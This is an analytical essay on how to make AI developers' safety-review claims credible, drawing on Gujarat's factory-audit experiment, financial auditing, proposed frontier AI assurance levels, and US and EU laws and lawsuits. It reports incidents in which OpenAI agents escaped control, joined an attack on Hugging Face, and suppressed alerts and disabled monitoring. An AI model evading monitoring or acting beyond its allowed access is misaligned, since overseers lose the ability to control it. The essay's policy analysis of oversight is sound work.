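Since 1996, Gujarat has required plants that could pollute heavily to submit a yearly environmental audit to the state's pollution regulator. Each plant in the experiment normally hired a private auditor, who visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollution in the air and wastewater, and reported the results. Audit teams needed relevant degrees, had to be recertified every two years, and could audit at most 15 plants a year. An audit firm could not keep the same client for more than three years running, and the regulator could decertify auditors for inaccurate reports.

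*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) showed how badly this system worked. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant in the study, cost about 40,000 rupees, but plants reported paying an average of 24,000. Auditors and plants said a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees (about $200). At those prices, auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported.

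The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. The researchers left 240 under the old system. For the other 233, which they chose at random, they changed four things:

1. They randomly assigned an auditor to each plant, and the plant had to use it.
2. They paid auditors from a central pool, at a flat rate of 45,000 rupees that covered the work and a modest profit.
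3. They sent engineering colleges on unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, typically about ten days later.
4. In the second year, they tied pay to accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000, and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also visited some plants under the old system, so the researchers could compare reported pollution with actual pollution in both groups.

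Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for suspended particles in the air, but the colleges found that 59% exceeded it. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit, often just below it. The reforms cut this false reporting by about 80%. Some audit firms worked in both groups at the same time and still reported more truthfully for the reformed plants, so the reforms hadn't simply attracted more honest firms.

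The regulator could learn much more from the reformed audits. Under the old system, about 56% of readings were really within the limit, and a favourable audit reading would have raised the regulator's confidence only to about 66%. At the reformed plants, a favourable reading would have raised that confidence from about 62% to 92%. These figures assume that auditors never reported a reading as over the limit when it was within it.

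The reformed plants also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations below that of the other plants (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). The fall was mostly in water pollution and came from the worst polluters. The share of readings within the legal limit barely rose, probably because the regulator rarely threatened to close plants that were slightly over the limit but usually took severe action against those more than ten times over it. Accurate reports seem to have reduced pollution mainly where the regulator was likely to punish it.

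The evidence on honest reporting is stronger than the evidence on pollution. A few very dirty plants account for part of the fall in pollution, which shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations if extreme readings are capped. Duflo and colleagues also introduced the reforms as a package, so they could not measure each one's effect. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonuses began, which suggests the bonuses helped, but the researchers had not randomised that change. They tentatively put the cost at $1,300 per plant and the benefit at $7,300. The experiment lasted only two years, and they warned that over a longer period the colleges might collude with the auditors.

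### What carries over to AI?

Copying the Gujarat reforms directly would be a mistake, because AI evaluators have far fewer clients than Gujarat's auditors. If a supervisor repeats a random fifth of all audit visits, an auditor who falsifies ten has only about an 11% chance that none of them is repeated. An AI evaluator might carry out only a few major reviews a year. If it softens its findings in one, the same rate of checking leaves an 80% chance that nobody repeats that review. A supervisor of AI reviews would therefore have to repeat at least part of nearly every important one.

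AI also has few qualified reviewers, and they specialise. Gujarat could assign plants to firms at random because dozens of firms could take the same measurements, but it would make little sense to send Apollo to assess a biological weapons risk and SecureBio to look for deception.

The lack of a settled standard is harder to solve. Gujarat had a legal limit for each pollutant, and a second team could measure the same chimney. AI evaluators have no agreed limit for deception, and two competent teams could design different tests and reach different conclusions. A second team can check whether the first ran its tests properly, but it can't easily show that the first team's judgement was wrong.

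The same audit firms behaved differently under different incentives, and this result probably does carry over to AI evaluators. So an evaluator's good reputation is not enough to show that it will report candidly under a particular contract.

### Credit ratings and company accounts

Credit rating agencies judge how likely borrowers are to repay their debts, and many are paid by the borrowers they rate. Duflo and colleagues cite two studies of how this affects ratings. Strobl and Xia (2011) compared ratings of the same companies from two agencies, one paid by borrowers and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by borrowers plausibly had more business at stake. Griffin and Tang (2011) compared how two teams at a single agency judged complex bundles of debt. The surveillance team was more accurate than the more commercially minded ratings team, and the gap between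 the teams predicted later downgrades, so at least part of the agency had the skill to do better.

In 2008, New York's attorney general reached an agreement with credit rating agencies that required issuers to pay for ratings upfront. This makes it harder for an issuer to pay only for a rating it likes. AI evaluators have a similar protection if their fee doesn't depend on their findings, as OpenAI promises. But an evaluator may still fear that the developer won't invite it back.

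Investors eventually find out whether a borrower repaid, so researchers can compare credit ratings with outcomes. Investors also have money at stake, so they may pay for an accurate rating. By contrast, a lenient review of a rare AI risk might never be exposed, and the people at risk have no obvious way to hire a reviewer together.

The best-known failure in financial auditing involved the energy company Enron. According to Brundage and colleagues, Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting. The consulting meant that Andersen was auditing work it had helped to design. After Enron collapsed, the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002 created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which decides who may audit public companies, inspects auditors' work, and can investigate and fine them. The law also limits the other services that auditors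 can sell to companies they audit.

Companies still choose and pay their auditors. Three former chairmen of the US financial regulator testified in favour of making companies change auditors regularly, but Congress didn't adopt the idea. PCAOB inspectors have repeatedly raised concerns about carelessness and box-ticking. A new inspector will find faults that previously went unnoticed, so these concerns don't show that audits got worse after 2002. The reform had no control group like the one in Gujarat, so it is hard to tell how much the board improved audits.

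Financial auditors can also spread their income over many clients. Some accounting rules treat a client as a threat to independence once it provides 10% or 15% of an auditor's fees. An auditor with equally large clients needs at least seven to stay under 15% and at least eleven to stay under 10%. An evaluator that works only with leading AI developers might struggle to find that many. Accountants also have established rules for a company's books. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reported that the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, objected to the laws partly because national and international AI standards were still developing.

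### The proposal in *Frontier AI Auditing*

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed a system for auditing the leading AI developers, borrowing from finance and other industries. Private auditors would use confidential information to check a developer's safety and security claims, and a body like the PCAOB would supervise the auditors. Some of the paper's many contributors work for METR, Apollo or Transluce, which could gain business from the plan, but they also know from experience what evaluators can't currently see.

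The audits would cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended AI behaviour, theft or tampering, and social harms such as emotional dependence on a chatbot. Auditors would examine the whole company, including its computing hardware and how it makes decisions. An accurate audit of one product could still mislead people about the company, for instance if the company used a more dangerous model internally or left the model's files poorly protected.

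Brundage and colleagues grade audits by AI Assurance Level (AAL), which describes how much confidence an audit supports. The level is not a safety rating, because an auditor could establish with high assurance that a company's safeguards are terrible. The costs and dates in the table are rough estimates by Brundage and colleagues.

| Level | Time and cost | What the auditor can examine | When it might be feasible |
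|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Several versions of a model, its written reasoning, and some internal documents | Already in use |
| AAL-2, moderate | Several months; $1 million or more | Some model internals and training records, full safety cases, past incidents, decision records, and staff in several departments | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | All models, training data and relevant staff, with continuing access to internal messages about safety | Possibly early 2027, with heavy investment |
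| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Everything at AAL-3, plus tamper-evident records, hardware checks and surprise inspections | Possibly late 2027, with heavy investment |

At AAL-1, the auditor relies heavily on what the company says. It could report, for example, that it found no evidence in three weeks of testing that a model can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. It could catch obvious gaps between a policy and the documents meant to support it, but would probably miss deliberate concealment and abilities that take a lot of skill to draw out.

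At AAL-2, the auditor relies mainly on evidence it gathers itself. It repeats a sample of the company's tests, checks that customers receive the model it examined, and looks at how the company made its decisions. It could confirm, for example, that staff followed the release procedure for a particular model. AAL-2 is the lowest level at which an audit would properly test many review claims, and it goes beyond the published scope of OpenAI's 2026 agreements. The auditor still assumes that the parts it sampled are typical and that the company isn't actively deceiving it.

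At AAL-3, the auditor can examine anything and watches major decisions as the company makes them. The auditor should catch most concealment, including large undisclosed training runs. Someone who thought the company would cheat whenever it could would still not want to rely on an AAL-3 audit when the stakes were very high.

AAL-4 is designed for that sceptic. Several audit teams work separately, experts try to defeat the monitoring equipment, and whistleblowers can earn rewards for reporting hidden computing power. Brundage and colleagues suggest that the United States and China might need this level to check each other's compliance with a safety agreement.

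In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-1 the peak of current practice and counted METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage report among the first examples. Much outside testing is more limited. Apollo, for instance, had three days with Astra, while AAL-1 typically takes a few weeks. METR's later access to Anthropic's internal systems looks closer to AAL-2, although Anthropic withholds its models' architecture. Brundage and colleagues want AAL-1 to be the minimum for leading AI systems and AAL-2 the near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

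The proposed safeguards for independence address many of the problems seen in finance. Lead auditors could not hold a direct stake in the company they audit, and everyone involved would disclose conflicts of interest. Audit firms would avoid depending on one client and keep auditing separate from consulting. People would have to wait before moving between a developer and its auditor, in either direction. Standard contracts would make it harder for a developer to shop around for an evaluator that accepts restrictive terms.

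Brundage and colleagues are less definite about who should pay. At AAL-3, someone other than the audited company would have to. They mention insurers, business customers, an industry levy and a fund run by a regulator, but don't choose between them because there is little evidence on how well each works. They also think allowing companies to choose their own auditors has caused recurring problems elsewhere. They wanted progress towards other payment models by the end of 2026.

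### Three ways to organise reviews

A developer can hire its own reviewer, as most do now. A public body or industry pool can assign and pay the reviewer, roughly as in the Gujarat experiment. Or a government can license private verifiers and let developers choose among them. The table rates a typical version of each.

| | Hired by the developer | Assigned and funded through a pool or public body | Licensed by government |
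|---|---|---|---|
| Selection | Weak: the developer chooses | Good: the developer can't shop around | Weak: the developer chooses from an approved list |
| Payment | Weak, unless the evaluator takes no money | Good: income doesn't depend on pleasing the developer | Weak: the developer usually pays |
| Access | Fair: sometimes deep, but the developer can refuse or withdraw it | Fair: strong only if the body can compel access | Fair: a licence may reassure a developer but doesn't open its doors |
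| Publication | Fair: the contract decides | Good, if the body sets the terms | Fair: the licence can set minimum contents for reports |
| Oversight of the reviewer | Weak: usually nobody repeats the work | Good, if a separate team repeats part of it | Fair: the government can set conduct rules but may not notice poor work |

Hired evaluators may see more because developers trust them. Anthropic agreed to give METR broad access, though no law required it. But even an evaluator that refuses payment, as METR does, needs the developer's consent to return, and Brundage and colleagues note that this may discourage unwelcome findings.

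Evaluators can also depend on developers for computing power. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face breach used about $400,000 worth of free OpenAI credits, according to the California State Senate's *California is deciding who may verify AI*. The investigators spent them on a model from the same family as one that took part in the attack. This doesn't mean OpenAI influenced the findings. But the credits alone were worth about as much as Brundage and colleagues expect an entire AAL-1 audit to cost, so an independent fund would have to cover much more than salaries.

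As a compromise, licensing can keep out unqualified reviewers, but a qualified reviewer may still benefit from being lenient. California's new auditing laws take roughly this approach and include some sensible rules on conflicts of interest. An auditor can't staff an audit with anyone who had material responsibility for its subject at the company within the previous 12 months, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. But Gujarat's old system also had certified auditors, limits on how long they could keep a client, and the threat of losing certification. Auditors still reported false results, because plants chose and paid them and nobody routinely repeated their measurements.

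A pool addresses that incentive, and so can public funding. The UK AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff and receives £66 million a year from the government, so it doesn't need developers' fees. But it has still had to rely on developers to provide their models, and it received Gemini 2.5 Pro only after the public did. To be sure of getting access, a publicly funded reviewer also needs a right to it.

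A public body also needs its own experts, because a regulator without them can hand the review back to the company without intending to give up control. Brundage and colleagues describe how the American aviation regulator let Boeing certify 96% of the parts of its 737 MAX aircraft. The Boeing employees who did this were supposed to represent the regulator, but in internal surveys 39% reported feeling undue pressure from management. Two of the aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people.

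### Are there enough reviewers to share?

The shortage of experts is probably the most serious practical objection to a pool. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full time on outside safety evaluations of the most advanced AI. METR has roughly 21 to 50 staff and Apollo 15 to 20. If only one organisation is qualified in a subject, a random draw will always pick it. Licensing doesn't solve the shortage either, and strict standards could worsen it at first.

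The pool could instead choose a lead auditor and let it bring in specialists. Brundage and colleagues also suggest training academics, many of whom already have the technical skills. Former employees of a developer could do narrow technical work on an audit that someone else leads, provided they disclose their interests. This would help with the lower assurance levels, but Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that evaluators could not immediately meet demand if every leading developer wanted the highest level.

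Leaks are more likely when competing developers share a small group of experts. The paper proposes monitored devices, work on company premises, legal penalties for leaks, and dividing sensitive information among several auditors. Companies use similar methods before mergers, when a "clean team" studies a rival's confidential data but stays out of commercial decisions. These measures would reduce the risk, though dividing up information makes it harder for any one auditor to see the whole company. Keeping auditors out doesn't guarantee secrecy either, since thieves have already stolen research from at least two leading AI companies.

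Developers could also reasonably worry about delay, since a release could wait months if the pool began looking for a reviewer only once the model was ready. It would be better to appoint a reviewer in advance for several years. The reviewer could then examine slow-changing areas such as security and management once or twice a year, and concentrate on what was different when a new model arrived. Automated monitoring could cover changes between reviews. Duflo and colleagues thought that longer assignments might suit industries where an auditor needs time to learn about a client. The term should be fixed, though, and the developer should have no say in renewing it, or the reviewer would again have a reason to please the developer.

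Even a well-organised system could give the public false comfort. Many people think a financial audit guarantees that there was no fraud, but an auditor promises only reasonable assurance. An announcement that a model had been "independently audited" could be just as misleading if the auditor spent three weeks on it and believed what the company said. The assurance levels help only if developers mention them, so a contract or licence could forbid a developer to advertise an audit without giving its level, date and main exclusions. Brundage and colleagues also warn against protecting companies from lawsuits in return for shallow audits, because a company could then gain legal protection without becoming much safer.

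The best arrangement would probably combine parts of all three. Licensing would set minimum qualifications, and a levy on developers would fund the pool. An appointing body would choose a lead auditor suited to the work, hear the developer's objections about genuine conflicts of interest, and pay a separate team to repeat part of each major review. Its board should include people from outside both the AI and auditing industries, as Brundage and colleagues recommend for their supervisory body. Otherwise, evaluators would have a reason to please whoever controlled the appointments.

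Developers could try this voluntarily by agreeing to accept whichever auditor the body appoints, but a developer that expected a bad report could refuse to join the pool.

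## What do the law and the threat of penalties add?

A legislature can make safety reviews compulsory, or it can leave them voluntary and punish developers that lie about them. Most American AI safety law in late 2026 is closer to the second approach. Whether it makes review claims more believable therefore depends on how large the penalties are and how often someone catches a lie.

### How large does a penalty have to be?

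A fine deters false claims in the same way as the risk of a damaged reputation, so its effect depends on its size multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. A developer with a 5% chance of paying a $1 million fine faces an expected cost of $50,000, which is trivial next to the revenue from a major model.

In the invented example of 2,000 releases, suppose the gains from lying are spread evenly between nothing and $100 million among the developers that the reviewer refused. With no penalty they all lie, and a claim of approval leaves the outsider's confidence at 70%. A $1 million fine with a 5% chance of detection deters only 0.05% of them. A $1 billion fine with the same chance of detection deters half, which raises the outsider's confidence to 79%. If the chance of detection then doubles to 10%, nobody gains by lying and confidence reaches 92%.

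This arithmetic leaves out legal costs, bad publicity and the risk to individual managers. In June 2026, for example, Florida sued OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, personally as well as the company. But the arithmetic still suggests a modest fine will have little effect unless false claims are easy to discover.

### What counts as a false statement, and what does it cost?

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers companies that train the models that take the most computing power to train. They may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from their models or how they manage those risks. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million also may not mislead people about whether they follow their own safety frameworks. A false claim that METR had checked a model for dangerous autonomy would probably fall under the law, while a false claim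 that outsiders had checked it for racial bias probably would not.

SB 53 exempts a statement that the developer made in good faith, provided it was also reasonable in the circumstances. An executive who sincerely believed and said that a safety board had approved three features, when it had approved one, might still break the law if he could easily have checked the board's decision.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and legislators modelled its final version closely on SB 53. The European Union's AI Act allows much larger fines. Under Article 101, the European Commission can fine a developer that intentionally or negligently gives it incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in response to a formal request. For a company with a turnover of €30 billion, the maximum would be €900 million. This rule covers only what a developer tells the Commission, so a misleading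 blog post wouldn't trigger it.

General consumer protection law is older and covers more kinds of statement.

| Law | Statements covered | Enforcer | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Catastrophic risk, its management, and compliance with the developer's safety framework | State attorney general | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same | State attorney general | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
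| EU AI Act, Article 101 | Information the Commission has requested | European Commission | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California's Unfair Competition Law | Misleading business statements of any kind | State attorney general and some local prosecutors | $2,500 per violation |
| Florida's deceptive practices law | Misleading statements to consumers | State attorney general and local prosecutors | $10,000 per violation |
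| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Act | Misleading statements to consumers | FTC | Usually no fine for a first offence, but an order that carries fines if the company breaks it |

The small sums in the table can mislead, because the total penalty depends heavily on how a court counts violations. California's Unfair Competition Law allows up to $2,500 per violation, so a company that made ten false statements would owe at most $25,000 if the court counted each statement as one violation. If the court instead counted each of 100,000 Californians who received a statement, the maximum would be $250 million. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for deceptively marketing pelvic mesh implants, at $1,250 per violation.

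The first public dispute over SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect. A watchdog group claimed that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, and OpenAI denied it (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). Watchdog groups can publicise suspected violations, but only the attorney general can seek the law's penalties.

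### A certifier that skipped its reviews

The closest precedent for a false review claim comes from online privacy. TRUSTe sold seals that websites displayed to show that it had checked their privacy practices. It told the public that it rechecked each site every year, but in 2014 the FTC alleged that it had skipped more than 1,000 of these checks between 2006 and 2013.

Under the FTC Act, a statement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to them. The FTC doesn't need to prove intent, and it did not have to show that the websites had mishandled anyone's data. By the same reasoning, a developer that advertised outside testing of every model and then skipped one could be liable even if that model turned out to be harmless. An evaluator that exaggerated its own work could be liable too.

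TRUSTe's promise of a review "every year" was also specific enough to disprove, because an investigator could count the years without one. "We take privacy seriously" would have been much harder to challenge, because American courts generally assume consumers know not to rely on a company's vague praise of its own product.

TRUSTe settled for only $200,000, or under $200 per missed review, after about seven years of this practice. The FTC's order also barred it from misrepresenting its certification process again, so a second offence could have cost far more. That order may have been a stronger deterrent than the payment for a company expecting to sell many more certificates.

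### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the July attack on Hugging Face and similar incidents. It was the first suit by a state over the cyberattacks, according to Reuters. The claims are untested and rest on the Unfair Competition Law and on public nuisance law, which covers conduct that harms a community or a considerable number of people.

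In his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, California Attorney General Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safety practices. According to the complaint, OpenAI said that it ran experimental tests under strict control and constant oversight, that it had robust monitoring of its models, that its research environments were secure enough to keep models from escaping and causing damage, and that it had suitable safeguards throughout development. Bonta alleges that OpenAI was in fact breaking its own internal policies, and that before the attack it missed or ignored signs that its agents had escaped.

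Those assurances concern what OpenAI's own staff and systems did, not outside review, so a court could find all of them deceptive without deciding whether anyone outside the company had examined a model. The suit still matters for review claims because it tests how general a safety statement can be and still count in court as a factual promise. "Constant oversight" is fairly vague, and OpenAI could argue that no reasonable person would take it literally. If California wins on wording like that, a developer would also have to be careful about saying "independently reviewed".

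OpenAI admitted after the attack that it had not monitored its agents in ways its own researchers considered important, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). It also told the attorney general that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, a higher number than it had disclosed publicly. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* notes that these are incidents the company reported, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. The figure gives little idea of how serious the typical incident was.

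That number may be the investigation's most useful result so far. Bonta alleges that OpenAI otherwise answered his subpoenas (legal demands for evidence) with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. A subpoena doesn't guarantee a full answer, but a state can ask a court to compel one. TIME couldn't do that when it questioned Google about Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The defendants are the OpenAI business and the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation, which the board's Safety and Security Committee belongs to. If the case reaches the exchange of evidence, California could ask for the committee's records on the models involved. OpenAI would probably resist, but this may still be a more realistic way for outsiders to learn what the committee decided than waiting for OpenAI to announce it.

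California wants the court to order safer testing and make OpenAI return money or give up profits from the alleged misconduct. It also seeks $2,500 from each defendant for every violation it proves. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the suit seemed to single out the company over a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified. No court had ruled on the allegations when the suit was first reported.

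Pusateri also said OpenAI had commissioned and published a separate independent report on the Hugging Face incident, according to The Vanguard's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). He presumably meant the investigation by METR and Redwood Research. That report supports OpenAI's claim to have been open after the attack, but it can't show that what OpenAI told the public beforehand was true.

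Florida's earlier suit, over harm to ChatGPT users, is more relevant to safety review. The Florida Attorney General alleges that OpenAI disregarded repeated warnings from experts inside and outside the company while falsely assuring users that its product was safe. These allegations are also untested, but if a court accepted them, "we consulted outside experts" would be a poor defence for a developer whose experts had advised against the release.

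### Who would report a false claim?

A penalty works only if somebody finds out about the lie, and employees are often the only people who know. Suppose five employees know that a reviewer refused a release, and each has an independent 10% chance of reporting a false announcement. The chance that at least one reports it is 41%, or 19% if only two employees know. In practice the chances aren't independent, since one dismissal can discourage all five from reporting.

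SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for reporting a violation of the law, or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. They can report to the attorney general, a federal authority, their managers, or a colleague with authority to investigate. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and regularly brief their officers and directors on the reports it receives. An employee who knew that a claim of outside approval was false could therefore report it, if the claim concerned a catastrophic risk.

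The protection has gaps that matter for review claims. Someone in marketing or finance who learned that a claim was false might not qualify under SB 53, though California's general whistleblower law could still help. SB 53 also offers little to outside directors, who aren't employees, even if the company misreported a decision by their board committee. Nor does the law list telling an evaluator such as METR as a protected way to report. The safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in October were in dispute with the company over that kind of communication, so SB 53 might not have helped them even if everything they told METR was accurate.

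European law goes further in some respects. Since August 2026 the EU's whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act. It can protect contractors as well as employees. In limited circumstances it can also protect people who go to the press, for example after the authorities have failed to act. But many of the people who know most about these reviews work in California, where the directive may not protect them.

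Investigators can also look for witnesses themselves. Bonta's office is asking anyone with relevant information to come forward, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*. Alabama went further in August, when it subpoenaed OpenAI and sought the name of everyone at the company who had raised a safety concern, according to The Next Web's *Alabama wants the name of everyone at OpenAI*. Such a list would tell investigators whom to interview. It could also discourage employees who want to raise a concern quietly, since an internal complaint could put their names in a government file and in front of the company's lawyers.

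In their subpoena, Alabama's lawyers defined the incident by reference to OpenAI's blog post as it stood on 6 August and Hugging Face's report as it stood on 19 August. If either company later edits its page, the subpoena still refers to the wording on those dates. Anyone checking a safety statement could take the same precaution.

### Will developers simply say less?

Developers can reasonably complain that anything they disclose can become evidence against them, while a company that says nothing makes no false statements. In October OpenAI reported that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. Bonta cited this in California's suit against the company, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI had promised in September to err on the side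 of disclosing incidents even when their significance was uncertain, and its lawyers may now have doubts about that promise.

Public Citizen and three other groups filed a private suit the same month against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under California's Unfair Competition Law. Much of the opening of Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) consists of the companies' own warnings about AI. The groups treat these warnings as accurate and argue that the companies have no realistic plan to prevent the harm. A developer could conclude from the suit that it is safer to be less frank about risks.

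Liability also affects how developers word review claims. A prosecutor can check four facts in "METR tested the final version for three weeks and found no serious problem" but almost none in "our models undergo rigorous review." A law against false statements could therefore lead developers to replace specific claims, most of them probably true, with vague ones that outsiders can't use.

The good-faith exemption in SB 53 reduces this effect, since a developer that checks its facts has little to fear from being specific. But the exemption gives developers no reason to publish unfavourable facts.

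Mandatory disclosure makes it harder for a developer with a bad result to pass for one that never had a review, which was the problem in Dye's theory. Under SB 53, a large developer that releases a new frontier model must publish a report summarising its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. The report has to address outside involvement even if there was none.

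The required summary is still much less than a full review claim. SB 53 doesn't make the developer publish the evaluator's report, and the developer can summarise "the extent to which" outsiders were involved very briefly. It can also redact material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must then describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. Readers therefore know that something is missing, and investigators may be able to obtain it later.

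Securities law can make companies disclose risks they would be unlikely to mention in an advertisement. A company that wants to sell shares to the American public has to file a document describing its material risks, and investors can sue over false or misleading statements in it without proving that the company meant to deceive them. According to the plaintiffs in the private suit, Anthropic warned in its filing of 10 November that a catastrophic AI incident could be too large for the entire insurance industry to cover.

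In such filings, companies tend to list every risk their lawyers can think of, because a warning protects them if the risk comes about. Investors therefore learn less from any single warning. A legal duty to discuss outside review could similarly lead every developer to copy the same standard paragraph. Legislators could avoid much of this by requiring specific facts, such as the evaluator's name, the version it tested, the dates and the verdict.

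### Laws that require a review

A law can also make the review compulsory. Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual independent audits of AI developers from 2028. When outsiders know that a developer must be audited, its silence about the result is much more suspicious than if audits were optional.

An annual audit is poorly suited to checking a claim about a particular release, though. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026 and GPT-6 Astra in September, so an auditor who visited each spring would have seen neither model just before its launch. A yearly audit works better for checking whether a company generally follows its release procedure. The auditor could pick several of the year's releases and ask to see the decision on each.

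A legal duty to have an audit doesn't by itself make the auditor independent, as Gujarat's factory audits showed. Unless the law provides otherwise, the developer will choose and pay the auditor. California's SB 813 and AB 1405 deal mainly with who is qualified to audit. They should make the term "independent auditor" harder to misuse, but such standards don't force a developer to hire an auditor. An early version of SB 813 would have given developers of certified models a defence against some injury lawsuits. Developers would then have had a strong reason both to seek certification and to prefer a lenient certifier.

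Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to have qualified independent evaluators test their most advanced models. They are exempt if the model is similar to, and at least as safe as, another that has already been through the process, or if they searched early enough and still can't find a qualified evaluator. The code suggests that a public call open for 20 working days would count as such a search, so the shortage of evaluators could become a common excuse.

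Under the code, the developer chooses the evaluator and sends the results to the EU's AI Office, part of the Commission. The public gets at most a summary. After a bad finding, the developer has to decide whether the risk is acceptable by criteria it set in advance, and may not go ahead if it isn't. The evaluator has no veto, but the Commission can demand more information, test the model itself, and ultimately order the developer to restrict or withdraw it. Signing the code is voluntary, though the AI Act's own duties apply either way. Meta declined to sign in 2025, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed to.

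The United States has no comparable federal requirement. Reuters reported in November that some members of Congress were proposing mandatory independent security audits for the most powerful models. A security audit might examine how well a company protects its systems but provide little evidence about whether a model was safe to release, so a developer that passed one could easily mislead the public. In 2025 President Trump signed an executive order aimed at blocking state AI safety laws, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*.

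In October 2025, shortly after SB 53 became law, Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode accused OpenAI of having tried to weaken the law. Cybernews' *OpenAI hounds AI safety advocate over alleged link to Elon Musk* (2025) reported his claim that the company had asked the governor to waive the requirements for any developer that does evaluation work with the federal government. OpenAI disputed Calvin's broader account of its conduct. Such a waiver would have let a developer avoid the duty to publish its results by citing its work with a government tester, whatever the tester had found.

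A court could also order outside review. Florida asked for a temporary injunction to stop OpenAI from working on frontier models without third-party oversight, according to Tom's Hardware's *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks*. A judge who granted this could decide who appoints the overseer and what it may publish. The order would apply only to OpenAI and would come after a long legal fight.

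The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on 29 September 2026, is the federal government's main alternative. Executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed what CBS News described as a voluntary statement of principles, with a promise of "robust internal controls". ITPro reported that OpenAI says it agreed under the Accord to independent assessments of its safety controls. OpenAI counts its agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire towards that commitment. It chose those four organisations and negotiated what each may see and publish. The Accord gives nobody the legal power to stop a release if one of them finds a serious problem.

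The Accord could still have some legal effect through consumer protection law. The FTC has repeatedly acted against companies that falsely claimed to take part in voluntary privacy programmes. A developer is free to ignore the Accord, but one that falsely told customers it had completed an independent assessment under the Accord could face the same kind of case as TRUSTe.
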